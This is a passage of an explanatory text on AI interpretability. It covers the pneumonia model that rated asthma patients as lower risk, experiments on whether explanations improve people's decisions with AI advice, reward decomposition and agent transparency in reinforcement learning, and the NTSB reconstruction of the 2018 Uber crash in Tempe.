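Developers usually measure performance on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. The pneumonia model that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma shows how misleading this can be. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told its history. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The best neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The score is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

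A rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers could have removed that rule, but they could not tell what else the neural network had learned. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients, although it was the most accurate model.

Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 20 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent looks accurate on the test data because the test patients also got intensive care. If doctors correct the prediction to 20 per cent, the measured accuracy falls, so anyone who chooses the model with the best test score will choose the dangerous one.

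Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM with pairwise terms on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It scored 0.858, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but this time doctors could see the pattern on a chart and remove that term without retraining the rest, which made the GAM a safer choice than the forest.

A readable chart helps only if its readers can recognise a false pattern, as the doctors could here. Post hoc explanations, despite their flaws, can also sometimes expose faults in an opaque model.

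### Choosing when a gap remains

Suppose a hospital has seriously tried interpretable models, and an opaque one still makes fewer mistakes. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that the hospital may use the opaque model if careful validation shows that it works. Doctors already use drugs on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Meanwhile, some treatments with convincing explanations have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that evidence of reliability serves patients better than a plausible explanation, provided that doctors use each system only for the task on which it was validated.

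The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it sets a standard that most models can't meet. A drug has to go through trials in which some patients receive it and others don't, while the pneumonia network had only a test score on old records. A trial in which doctors followed the network's advice would probably have revealed the danger to patients with asthma, but only after some of them had died. A readable model revealed the problem before anyone was harmed.

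Rudin would question whether the hospital faces this choice. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) describe a conference at which a speaker asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything about the operation but had a 15 per cent death rate, and a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2 per cent death rate. All but one of those who voted chose the robot. Rudin and Radin object that the question assumed the trade-off and so made it seem inevitable, and that nobody had asked why the robot had to be a black box.

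In her 2019 paper, Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule seems hard to object to, because it requires only a few extra training runs and would let a hospital see whether it is giving up interpretability for ten percentage points of accuracy or for half a point. Neither rule settles what to do if the gap is large. The gap may well be large for reading X-rays, and London's argument then applies fully.

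People who work with models don't always choose the most accurate one. Hammann and Wouters asked cost experts at a German car manufacturer which model they would use to estimate the cost of new products. In most situations, the experts preferred a linear regression or a comparison with similar past products, even though a collection of decision trees was more accurate. Explainability mattered more to them in early development, in unpredictable projects, and when the estimate was far from the target. In these situations they expected to question the estimate and defend it to others, and a number alone wouldn't have helped them much. A borrower who wants to contest a refusal is in a similar position.

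Some philosophers think that critics of opaque models ask more of machines than of people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (John Zerilli and colleagues, 2019) argues that human decisions are opaque too. A judge can give reasons, but nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain, and people's accounts of their own motives are often unreliable. Zerilli and his colleagues conclude that if we accept explanations from people in terms of beliefs and goals, we should generally accept explanations at a similar level from machines, without demanding details of their inner workings.

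*Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2022) argues that in some situations, notably automated transport, automated systems should meet a stricter standard of explanation than people. If a human driver fails to brake for a cyclist, it would be reasonable for the driver to explain that they took the cyclist for a shadow. When a self-driving car makes the same mistake, engineers need to know which part of the system failed, because they can repair that part and because thousands of other cars may be running the same software.

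That seems right for lending too. A faulty model affects everyone who applies, not just the applicants who see one prejudiced loan officer. A machine can also meet a higher standard more easily, because an auditor can rerun it on altered applications but can't make a loan officer forget an applicant and decide again.

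## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Hospitals and lenders that use an opaque model often leave the final decision to a person, hoping that an explanation of the model's advice will help that person notice when the advice is wrong. Even a faithful explanation may not help, because people can misread it, ignore it or find it more convincing than they should. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to some people but not others and comparing their decisions.

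### What an experiment has to compare

Suppose a lender wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers. It takes 100 past applications with known outcomes and counts the correct decisions under four conditions. The results are invented.

| Who decides | Correct decisions (of 100) | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70 | | |
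| System alone | 80 | | |
| Officers with advice | 76 | 70 | 14 |
| Officers with advice and explanation | 78 | 75 | 17 |

Officers who get advice with explanations make 8 more correct decisions than officers alone, but 6 of these come from the advice and only 2 from the explanations. A researcher who compared only these two groups would wrongly credit all 8 to the explanations. The lender would get the best results by using the system without the officers. Researchers use the terms *synergy* or *complementary performance* only when people with the system do better than both people alone and the system alone.

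The explanations still seem to add 2 correct decisions. However, *overreliance*, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong, also rose, from 14 to 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations. The officers didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. They just agreed more often, and whether that raises accuracy depends on the system:

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · w

Here a is the share of cases in which the system is right, r is the share of right advice that people follow, and w is the share of wrong advice that they reject. The explanations raise r from 0.875 to about 0.94 and lower w from 0.30 to 0.15. With a at 0.80, accuracy rises from 76 to 78 per cent. If the officers responded in the same way to a system that is right only 60 per cent of the time, their accuracy would fall from 64.5 to about 62 per cent. With these changes in r and w, explanations improve accuracy only if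 the system is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. Almost any text that persuades people to follow a very accurate system can therefore seem useful.

Trust and felt understanding need to be measured separately. Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires, which are a poor guide to decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites 2020 work by Buçinca and co-authors in which neither people's ratings nor their results on simplified tasks predicted how well they decided with the system's help.

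### Experiments before 2025

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people decide better with a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants could see its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the conditions differed in little besides presentation.

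People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-feature model, even though copying it would have made them more accurate on typical apartments. In the first experiment, they also said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not rely on it more.

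More worryingly, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its mistakes less. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted participants from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they showed some people a note that the apartment was unusual, and the readable model's disadvantage almost disappeared.

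Other early studies seemed more encouraging because accuracy rose when people got explained advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) added the missing comparison with the system alone. The table shows four of these studies; the last is the apartment study.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
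| Guess a person's income category | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
| Judge the nutrition in a meal | 46% correct | 75% | 74% |
| Estimate apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In each case, the AI alone would have made the best decisions. Such tasks also leave people little room to improve on the AI, because someone who spots fake reviews barely better than chance will seldom catch an error by a system that is right 87 per cent of the time.

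Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument.

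People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on every task, so synergy is possible. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and confidence figure. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, this pattern was weaker when the highlighting covered words for both possible answers. A beer review may begin with praise and end in disappointment, and a reader who sees only the praise highlighted can easily stop there. Bansal and colleagues tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve decisions either. The earlier reanalysis by Guo and colleagues included the two review tasks from this study.

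The participants in the studies above were all laypeople, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI advice, they got 73 per cent of the diagnoses right. Advice from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. The study also used deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and 9.1 points with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The highlighting therefore did not reliably protect even clinicians against a crudely biased model.

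### What the experiments add up to

Experiments differ in their tasks, participants and systems, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. They put the results on a common scale using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If officers get 70 of 100 decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means 5 more correct decisions.

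In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 370 results, mostly on systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

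People do better with AI's help than without it, but on average the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. This held for both generations of systems. The comparison with the better of the two rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. Without the outliers, the difference shrinks to −0.20.

The two analyses seem to disagree about explanations, but their results are compatible because they use different baselines. In the 2024 analysis, explanations did not help people and AI together outperform the better of the two. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people alone. If explanations merely make people agree more with an AI that outperforms them, people will improve on their own performance without reaching the AI's. In these experiments the AI clearly outperformed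 people on decision tasks, though not on creative ones. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

Another reason for caution is that AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the new analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on another company's model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked at the extraction stage, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that different models can make similar errors.

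Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for why explanations had failed in the 2024 data. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (participants never learned which answers were correct). In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = +0.30), though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on just 24 results. Studies without explanations showed no comparable benefit from feedback.

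This makes sense, because people would struggle to learn which explanations accompany bad advice without being told when the advice was bad. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide where decisions matter most. A loan officer waits a year or two to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

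### Do people read the explanations?

Spillner and colleagues planned to study trust but changed their plans when they found that participants paid little attention to the explanations. They analyzed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would finish their degree or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final prediction.

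One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it, 87 per cent missed it, even though they had all passed an ordinary attention check. In 45 per cent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds between the AI's suggestion and their final choice. They were not just clicking at random, since accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's suggestions. (The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73.3 per cent, so copying it would have worked slightly better.)

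The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This saves effort, but it also makes people least likely to read an explanation carefully when they and the system make the same mistake.

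The format of an explanation also affects how long people take. They took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none, and about twice as long with highlighted data. Final choices that took more than 20 seconds were less accurate than those made in under two seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the difficult cases.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 participants each decide on eight loan applications, either alone, with an AI's advice, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. Feature attributions, the kind most researchers have studied, did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Counterfactuals did best, although participants found them less understandable. When the AI was right, people who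 saw counterfactuals followed it more often and with less mental effort, but this is not evidence that counterfactuals help people catch the AI's mistakes.

People's preferences also vary more than theories of explanation suggest. Miller concluded from research on human conversation that people want contrastive and selective explanations. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios about loans, medical diagnoses, self-driving cars and film recommendations. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, and ratings depended on the kind of decision and on the reader. Participants rated the explanations but made no decisions, so their preferences may not match what would help them, as happened with the counterfactuals in the loan experiment.

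Language models complicate this because they can rewrite the same explanation in any style. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) used this ability to vary the tone of AI-generated texts. Participants were given neutral texts and texts in another tone, such as formal, humorous or authoritative, and rated how much they wanted to see a film, how far they agreed with a controversial proposal, or how likely a defendant was to reoffend. For the controversial proposals, tone affected people's answers regardless of age, gender or personality. For films and reoffending, the effect depended on the reader, with older people more susceptible.

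Choices about films and opinions have no correct answer, so this experiment mostly cannot show whether tone made decisions better or worse. It does show that an explanation can change a decision through its tone rather than its reasons. A joke about a defendant's prior convictions carries no more information than a plain list of them. Experiments on explanations from language models therefore need a comparison group that gets equally fluent text without the real reasons, just as the hotel review experiment compared real highlighting with random highlighting.

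### When explanations do help

The disappointing averages hide some conditions under which explanations work. The best-supported one concerns effort. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats overreliance as partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the cost of checking advice against the benefit. Suppose a person expects a benefit b from checking, would need effort t to do the task again from scratch, and effort e to check the explanation. An explanation then changes this person's behaviour only if

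e < b < t

If t is smaller than b, the person can and will check the advice without an explanation. If e is larger than b, the explanation isn't worth reading. In the mazes used in Vasconcelos's research, t can be larger than b and e smaller than b, because finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can quickly follow a drawn route and see whether it crosses a wall.

The results fit this account. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard. When the explanations were harder to understand, participants used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for correct answers. In a further test, participants gave up some of their pay to get an AI's help on a harder task, or to get help from an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

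Most automated decisions are harder to verify than mazes. If a system reports that an applicant lost 25 points for a debt of 12,000, a loan officer can check the debt against the file in seconds, but nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay. An explanation can therefore make some of the inputs easy to verify, but not the prediction itself. The condition also depends on how much the person cares. A participant who gets a flat fee for 15 cases has little at stake (a low b), which may be why so many people in the dropout study barely glanced at the explanations. A doctor has much more at stake but also less time per case, and operators of vehicles or control rooms may have only seconds.

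Explanations can also help by supplying information that people lack or have overlooked, as the highlighted words seem to have done for fake hotel reviews. The note about the strange apartment also drew attention to the fact that made the model's price implausible, without explaining how the model calculated it. But this requires someone to know which facts people will overlook. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew where their model would fail because they had picked the apartments for that purpose.

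A different approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Buçinca and co-authors tested three such designs, which they called *cognitive forcing*, including one that required people to make their own decision first. Participants changed the ingredients of a meal, for example to make it low in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that participants liked them less.

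The apartment experiments offer some support. In one of them, participants estimated all the prices before they knew that a model existed, and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at 1.0 million dollars, sees a prediction of 1.4 million and moves to 1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. But people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had already noticed the odd apartments.

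People who make a first choice may still not study what follows. Everyone in the dropout study had made one, and most of those who were shown the hidden instruction still missed it. Making a first choice also adds time to every case, including the many in which the advice is right.

Thinking first may also suit some people better than others. *Need for cognition* is a personality trait that describes how much a person seeks out and enjoys mental effort. According to Cau and Spano, participants in the meal experiment who were high in this trait generally performed better, while those low in it found the task more demanding. A later nutrition study gave people an explanation without a recommendation, so they had to reach the conclusion themselves, and those high in need for cognition again learned more. If this holds generally, such designs would mainly help the people who already do best.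 But Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy or effort between the two groups on loan applications, and Vasconcelos's maze experiments found no effect of the trait on overreliance. Given these mixed results, a bank would be unwise to use a personality test to decide which interface each employee gets.

### Better understanding or only more acceptance?

A good explanation can also make a decision easier to accept for the person who has to live with it. UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment on this by researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got none. Participants answered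 on seven-point scales.

| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large changes for a few sentences of explanation. The researchers attribute them to a sense that the procedure was fair, and above all that the court respected the person. This feeling of respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. The researchers suggest that explanations can make courts that use AI seem more legitimate.

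A litigant who understands a ruling better may have good reason not to appeal it. If an explanation shows her that the court considered her evidence and that the law is against her, she avoids the cost of a hopeless appeal. Being treated with respect also matters in itself, even to someone who loses.

But the reported results don't show that participants understood more. The press release mentions no test of whether they could predict another ruling, find an error or say what would have changed the outcome. The explanation of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the explanation of how it had reached its recommendation. A general description of a system contains no facts about the litigant's own case, so she can't use it to check whether the court got them right. The similar effects suggest that participants were responding largely to having received an explanation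 at all. They were also only imagining the ruling, and people who have lost their home or custody of a child might be harder to reassure.

Whether a lower intention to appeal is good depends on how many of the rulings are wrong. Appeals are one of the main ways courts discover errors, and a litigant who trusts a mistaken ruling will not appeal it. Similarly, a friendly letter about how carefully the lender developed its scorecard might persuade the loan applicant to accept the refusal. If the letter instead stated her recorded debt as 12,000, she might be angry, but she could see that the figure is out of date and get the loan.

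Researchers could separate the two effects by planting an error in half of the rulings, such as a wrong date or a fact about somebody else. If explanations improve understanding, people should appeal sound rulings less often and flawed ones more often. If they appeal both kinds less often, the explanations have only made them more willing to accept whatever the court decides.

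## What changes when a system acts in a complex, changing environment?

A loan application stays the same while an officer reads it, but the road in front of a car does not. A system that steers a vehicle or carries out a long task takes one action after another, and each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next. Four things make an environment complex, and a self-driving car behind a slow delivery van has to cope with all of them:

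- *Partial information.* The van hides part of the road ahead.
- *Delayed effects.* Staying behind the van costs little now, but the car may miss a green light a minute later.
- *Other actors.* If the car indicates, the driver in the next lane may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap.
- *Shifting conditions.* Rain lengthens the stopping distance, and roadworks may have moved the lanes since the developers collected their data.

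The reason for an action in a complex, changing environment includes what happened earlier and what may happen next. A lender can explain a refusal with the applicant's file and the scorecard, because nothing else went into the decision. A self-driving car, however, might brake on an empty street because a ball rolled across it two seconds ago and a child may run after it. A saliency map of the current camera image could not show either reason, because it could only highlight parts of the empty street.

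### Policies, values and rewards

Many systems that take a sequence of actions learn by *reinforcement learning*. After each step, the system receives a *reward*, a number set by its designers, such as plus 1 for progress along the route or minus 100 for a collision. The *state* is whatever the system has recorded about the situation, which can include its memory of the ball. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes the system as continually updating its policy to maximise expected future reward.

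A *value function* estimates that future reward. The value of taking action a in state s, and following the policy from then on, is

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and slowing down to let another car merge loses 2 points now but gains 1 point in each of the next three steps. The value of slowing down is −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 0.44. If not slowing down has a value of 0, the system will slow down, although someone who looked at just the current step would see only the loss of 2 points.

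A single value hides what the system expects to gain and lose. *Reward decomposition* splits the reward into named parts and learns a separate value function for each, so the total value is the sum of the parts:

Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_progress(s, a)

Suppose the car behind the van can brake or change lane, and the system has learned these values:

| Action | Safety | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
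| Brake | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Change lane | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Difference | +3 | −2 | +1 |

Braking scores 9 and changing lane scores 8, because braking scores 3 more on safety and only 2 less on progress. The totals alone would show that braking scored higher, but not why. The split also shows how close the decision was, since changing lane would have scored higher on these values if the designers had given progress more than one and a half times as much weight.

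According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), researchers proposed in 2017 splitting rewards to make learning more efficient, and others suggested in 2019 that the parts could explain single decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the last row of the table a *reward difference explanation*. With many types of reward, the list of differences gets long, so a *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. If braking is better by 3 for safety, 0.4 for courtesy and 0.2 for fuel, but worse by 2 for progress and 0.5 for comfort, safety alone is enough, because 3 is more than the combined disadvantage of 2.5.

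Several studies showed the benefits of reward decomposition on toy problems and Atari games. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* applied it to a robot arm that grasps objects and a flying agent that has to land, and turned the values into pictures and sentences built from templates.

The method explains a choice by citing the system's forecasts, but it doesn't explain the forecasts. Changing lanes may have scored only 5 for safety because a motorcycle was approaching from behind, or because the system mistook a shadow for a motorcycle. The names can also mislead, since "safety" means whatever the designers chose to reward. The scores must also be based on the same future behaviour. If the safety value were calculated for a car that drives with extreme caution from now on, and the progress value for one that hurries, the two numbers would describe futures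 that can't both happen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that explanations based on rewards may help laypeople understand how a system's objectives influence its decisions, but that further steps are needed before anyone can act on the explanations. To fill these gaps, some other methods show the states that the system expects an action to lead to, and one learns which earlier steps contributed most to the final reward.

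### What an operator has to know

A person supervising a moving vehicle may have only seconds to understand what is happening, without the time an engineer has to study a table of values. Human-factors researchers call what this person needs *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can reach one level and fail at the next, for example by seeing a cyclist without realising that the gap is closing. Researchers often test situation awareness by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions such as "Which ship will cross your path first?"

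When software is in control, the operator also needs to know what it is doing. In 2014, Chen and co-authors based a model of *agent transparency* on Endsley's levels, in which each level adds information to the one before. The table applies the model to a self-driving car.

| Level | The operator | The system displays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | perceives | its goals and current actions | Slowing to 20 mph |
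| 2 | comprehends | its reasoning | Cyclist ahead, gap closing |
| 3 | projects | the outcome it expects | Will pass the cyclist in 6 seconds |

Reward decomposition belongs mostly at level 2, because it shows the trade-off behind an action. It helps little at level 3, since an operator can't work out from "8 for safety" where the car will be in six seconds.

Even with a perfect display, operators can lose the skills they need to take over when an automated system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to monitor the system and handle its failures. Operators then get little practice, yet failures tend to happen in unusual conditions that demand more skill than usual. The more reliable the system is, the less practice they get. If a system fails once in 1,000 hours, an operator who works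 1,600 hours a year takes over about three times in two years. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, she takes over about once in six years. Only training, for example in a simulator, can replace the lost practice.

### Experiments with transparent automation

Researchers have tested how transparency affects people who supervise aircraft, ships and military vehicles. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a report for Australia's defence department, reviews studies of transparency's effects on performance, response time, situation awareness, usability and workload. Reviews and meta-analyses in this field indicate that people can use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, without taking longer to decide or feeling more burdened. These results are more encouraging than those of most experiments on explained advice, perhaps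 because transparency displays often give operators information they lack, such as the system's plan for the next minute.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships to avoid collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on the same kind of system, found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

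Results vary between experiments. A US Army experiment compared three displays: the first showed a system's status, the second added its reasoning, and the third also added its projections. Operators' workload and their answers to questions about the situation did not differ significantly between the displays. Only the group that saw status and reasoning, without projections, came to trust the system more. In another experiment, people who supervised a larger number of autonomous systems at once had a higher workload and lower situation awareness, though transparency helped with both.

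Participants in such experiments know that researchers are watching and that something will probably happen soon. An operator on an uneventful night shift lacks both of these reasons to stay alert, so the experiments probably overestimate how much a display helps her.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote in a paper for a September 2026 conference that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". Users, organisations and authorities all need to know what a system is for, what its limits are and what its outputs mean. A pilot might need a single line she can read before acting, while an authority approving the system needs far more. EASA also said that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants a workable human role that includes training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override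 the system and recover.

EASA is still turning these principles into rules. It published a proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes this as the first of two steps, with a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

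EASA's technical guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until the latest draft of its AI concept paper, on which EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August. The draft also covers "advanced automation", in which the user may be in a different place from the system or absent during the operation. If nobody is there to read a display, any explanation has to be sent to someone elsewhere or given afterwards.

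### Why the car in Tempe did not brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed what the system did, second by second.

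The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash. It predicted an object's path from its *tracking history* (its earlier positions) and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using that object's tracking history.

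That last rule mattered because one position is not enough to calculate a velocity:

velocity = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

After each change, the system had only the newest position, x₂. It had to start again as if the woman had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
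| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never predicted that she would walk across the road. When it kept a classification long enough to build up a new history, it predicted from her assumed goal that she would move along the left lane, like a car or a cyclist. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

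The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. They had also worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design ruled out braking hard just to soften an impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

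The earlier predictions mattered because the car soon ran out of room to stop. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within the designers' limits. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and still about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds, but only a little over 20 metres away at 1.2 seconds.

The car failed to brake because of the sequence of classifications, the rule about tracking history and the goals the designers had assumed, so an explanation of any one output would have missed the cause. At 2.6 seconds, a saliency map might have shown that the wheels made the system classify the woman as a bicycle, which was a reasonable mistake. Investigators could find the cause because Uber gave them data and video from the whole 39-minute trip and a playback of the sensor recordings. By comparing the log with the design rules, they could match each prediction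 to the change that came before it. By the time the NTSB adopted its report, 20 months after the crash, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

None of this could have helped the operator in those 5.6 seconds. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also found that an attentive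 operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

A driver who was looking elsewhere would hardly have noticed a written explanation on the tablet, but might have noticed a loud warning. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted a collision warning and automatic brakes, but both were switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Like the tornado alert that tells people to take action, the warning would have explained almost nothing, but it would have come in time, sounding 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had not responded, the brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

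### Can people learn from superhuman play?

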